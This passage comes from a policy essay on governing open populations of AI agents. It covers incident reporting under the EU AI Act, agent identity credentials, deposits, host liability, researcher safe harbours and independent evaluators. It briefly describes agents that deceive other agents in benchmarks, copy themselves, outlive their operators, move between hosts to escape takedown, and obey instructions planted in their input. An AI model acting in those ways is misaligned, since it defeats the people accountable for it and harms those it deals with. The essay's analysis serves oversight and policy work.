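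The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems come closest to covering groups of agents. Article 72 requires providers to collect data on their systems' performance throughout their lifetime and, where relevant, to analyse how they interact with other AI systems. Article 73 normally gives providers 15 days to report a serious incident. But each provider has only its own records. If one company's agent sends a false invoice and another company's agent pays it, somebody has to compare the two companies' logs to find the problem, because the first shows only a sent message and the second only a routine payment.

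Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations give each agent only the access it needs, track agents individually, and check after deployment that changes in the model or its surroundings haven't altered how the agent works. It warns that several agents interacting can produce unpredictable outcomes, but its advice is for the organisation that deploys them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its agent standards initiative with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same year. Their request for information on agent security treats threats among multiple agents as a separate subject. A standard could make logs from different companies compatible, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to share them.

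Ruan (2026), in *Governance by Design*, argues that frameworks like these suit agents inside one organisation but can't govern an internet-wide population, even in combination. Ruan derives 64 functions from the sociologist Talcott Parsons' theory of what a society needs, and finds evidence for at most 19% of them among OpenClaw agents. The percentage means little unless one accepts that agents need the institutions of a human society, such as an equivalent of kinship. Ruan also works for the NetX Foundation, which promotes its own blockchain for governing agents. The narrower point about coordination doesn't depend on Parsons, and Reid and colleagues reach it independently, finding that companies routinely fail to share incidents they discover internally.

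The EU's existing powers didn't give it early warning of the July attack on Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. The Commission now has channels for complaints from the public and from businesses that build on a model, and another for whistleblowers. National authorities, which will enforce most of the high-risk rules, are behind schedule. By March, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their point of contact was.

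Researchers, companies and government institutes from 13 countries contributed to a list of shared research priorities from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore. The priorities included observing agents in the field as they interact on the web, developing ways to monitor the providers of agents' computing, and finding the points where people can best intervene. The contributors also suggested that AI companies pool incident reports, as rival aircraft makers pool accident data. The list is not binding, but it gives official support to the kind of field research that open-ended deployment requires.

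A shared report could omit private messages and still give the kind of failure, the versions involved, the exposure and a transaction identifier. With that information, an investigator could match the two halves of the invoice fraud.

Stopping a failure that is already spreading is harder to organise. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, and a single marketplace for agents could do the same. According to Reid and colleagues, no operator can halt a cascade across several platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for interrupting a service. Legislators could protect operators who suspend a service briefly and in good faith. Competitors who exchange warnings would need similar protection from accusations of collusion.

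### Dealing with strangers

Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assume that any unknown counterparty in an open environment may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. A scammer can behave well for weeks to earn trust. Agents also seem to be poor judges of character. In one benchmark they cite, based on the party game Werewolf, agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly even for competent human players. In another experiment, one persuasive adversary in a group debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

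An organisation can respond by staying out of open environments altogether. If it goes in, Reid and colleagues describe two very different designs.

Locking the agent down means giving it a narrow task, a fixed procedure and few tools, so that someone who tricks it can do little damage. For example, a customer service agent might be able to look up an order but not issue a refund. Before release, testers pose as hostile customers, then play the part of the agent's own model trying to get around its limits.

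A general-purpose agent that joins a network of trust keeps its freedom but follows voluntary standards that let it find other agents, check who is behind them and refuse to deal with those it can't verify. Much of this doesn't exist yet. The cryptographic standards are ready, but nobody has set up a widely trusted issuer of agent identities. Payment networks are further along. Since January 2026, Mastercard's system in Australia has let the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase on a cardholder's behalf.

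Limits on an agent can also replace trust in the other party. If one seller in 1,000 is a fraud who takes $500 from each victim, the average loss is 50 cents per deal. A check that costs ten cents per deal and catches 90% of frauds saves 45 cents. If the agent can't spend more than $20 on any deal, the average loss falls to two cents, and the check costs more than it saves. Spending caps don't protect secrets, though, because an agent that can read its owner's whole mailbox can leak all of it in conversation without spending anything.

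The advice may influence liability, because courts often ask whether someone took reasonable care. Once official guidance warns against letting an agent obey anyone who emails it, an operator who does so will find it harder to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

### When no operator answers

Reid and colleagues note that current law traces harm back to a person or company with obligations. An agent that pays for its own computing may have outlived its operator, or the operator may have launched it anonymously. Giving such an agent legal personhood would let a victim sue it, but this would help only if the agent had money that a court could seize, and the person who launched it would have an incentive to leave it with very little.

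Courts could look instead to the people who made the harm possible. Whoever launched an agent has the clearest responsibility, even for copies they believed they had shut down. Developers are a harder case. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but it exempts free open-source software supplied non-commercially. Nor does it allow claims for pure financial loss or a breach of privacy alone, which are the most common harms in the agent trials.

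In an open population, there may be nobody to blame for a harm even if every agent has an operator. Reid and colleagues point out that many individually reasonable actions can add up to harm without any decisive contributor. For example, if 1,000 agents each make one sensible request to a small website and the site collapses, it makes little sense to sue the operator whose agent made the last request.

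Better identification would solve part of the problem. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) observe that people can copy agents at machine speed, so an ordinary account name doesn't establish which agent acted or who must pay. They propose an identity with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a record of its usual behaviour, a cryptographic key, and a time-limited authorisation from an accountable human. The authorisation matters most for liability. If a person had to renew it every month, an agent whose owner had disappeared would, within a month, lose access to every service that checked for it.

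But an agent can still deal with services that don't check credentials, and a criminal can pay someone else to sign. One person could also authorise thousands of agents, so Reid and colleagues suggest allowing each person only one root credential and letting others see which agents belong to the same owner. This would reduce anonymity, which some people have good reasons to want. If people trusted the issuer to keep names secret, a credential could prove that a verified person stands behind an agent and reveal the name only on a court's order.

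*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a sanction that works without finding an agent's owner. Agents would put up a deposit. If they broke the rules, they would lose it and the system would suspend their payments. The deposit has to be large. If a fraud earns $1,000 and the system catches one in five, the deposit must exceed $5,000 to make the fraud unprofitable on average. Few honest hobbyists could afford that, and the scheme covers only agents that choose to join.

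For the others, leverage lies with the companies an agent depends on:

- **Hosts** can switch off a machine or turn away unidentified customers, but one lax host is enough to keep an agent running.
- **Payment companies** have fewer substitutes, although an agent can switch to a currency that no issuer can freeze.
- **Platforms** such as X can cut an agent off from its customers.
- **Makers of sealed processors** can stop vouching for a machine. The agent would keep running, but strangers could no longer verify its code.

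Making hosting companies liable for everything an agent does would probably lead them to refuse agents. A narrower rule would make a host liable only if it failed to act on a credible warning by a deadline. The deadline would have to be short, because an agent that moved every twelve hours would always be gone before a 24-hour limit ran out. Hosts would also have to share the warning with each other, along with the address of the wallet that paid for the machine.

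None of this compensates people already harmed by an untraceable agent. Many countries have a fund for victims of uninsured or hit-and-run drivers, and a levy on agents' payments could finance a similar fund. It would start very small, because a 1% levy would raise about $6,400 a month at the volume Jin and colleagues counted for the x402 protocol.

### Access for outside researchers

Regulators with a few dozen staff will need help from outside researchers, who currently risk lawsuits or the loss of their accounts. A safe harbour is a promise not to take action against researchers who test a system in good faith and follow agreed rules, for example on protecting private data and reporting flaws before publishing them. A company can make this promise only for its own service, which is a problem in an open population. If Meta allowed researchers to plant harmless instructions on Moltbook,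 the owners of the agents that obeyed could still object. Only a law could settle such objections, and it would have to leave bystanders free to claim compensation for real damage.

EU law may restrict some studies even with the companies' consent. Since August, it has required that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system. Waiting until after a trial to tell volunteers which messages came from agents could conflict with this rule.

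Safe harbour helps researchers study what they can reach from outside, which doesn't include a developer's logs. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that each leading developer engage at least one independent evaluator to review its tests and risk reports. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that the evaluator would not be allowed financial ties to the developer, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. Developers would also have to publish a risk report every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

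Someone reviewing a company's report depends on what the company put in it. Amodei conceded in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, sets out principles for legislation. The third is to place evaluators inside the companies with access like that of employees (as summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

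During the Hugging Face attack, an evaluator already inside OpenAI could have searched the message board while the agents were still using it. But such evaluators would see little of what happens on an operator's own computer or between agents from different makers, so they would improve knowledge of models and companies' internal agents much more than knowledge of open populations.

Privacy and trade secrets also limit evaluators' access. Anthropic's own researchers couldn't read the customer records in its study of agent autonomy, so an evaluator with an employee's access rights might not be able to either. To protect trade secrets, companies can redact what evaluators publish instead of restricting what they see, on terms like those METR had for its October assessment of Anthropic.

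### Who bears the cost

Amodei's November plan was received coldly outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would write rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Anthropic already has an agreement that lets outsiders investigate its security incidents, so a legal duty to admit evaluators would burden it less than a rival without such an agreement.

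That is a reason to be careful about who writes the details, but the charge is weaker for rules that cover only the leading developers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five of them, all of which can afford an evaluator. It also suggests that with so few companies, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. Government assessors would not depend on developers for contracts, though they could still lose their best staff to those companies.

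Rules for everyone who operates an agent would favour large firms much more. A $500,000 annual assessment would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with $1 billion in sales, and 50% at one with $1 million. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the EU's recent amendments simplify some duties for smaller organisations, which reduces this burden.

A firm's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its agents are. One person can launch an agent that copies itself and holds its own money, while a bank with 50,000 employees may run a chatbot that only gives customers its opening hours. Thresholds based on how much an agent can spend, whether it can copy itself and how quickly someone can stop it would spare most small businesses without exempting that one person. Regulators would find these thresholds harder to check than a headcount, because an operator can give an agent a new tool in an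 afternoon.
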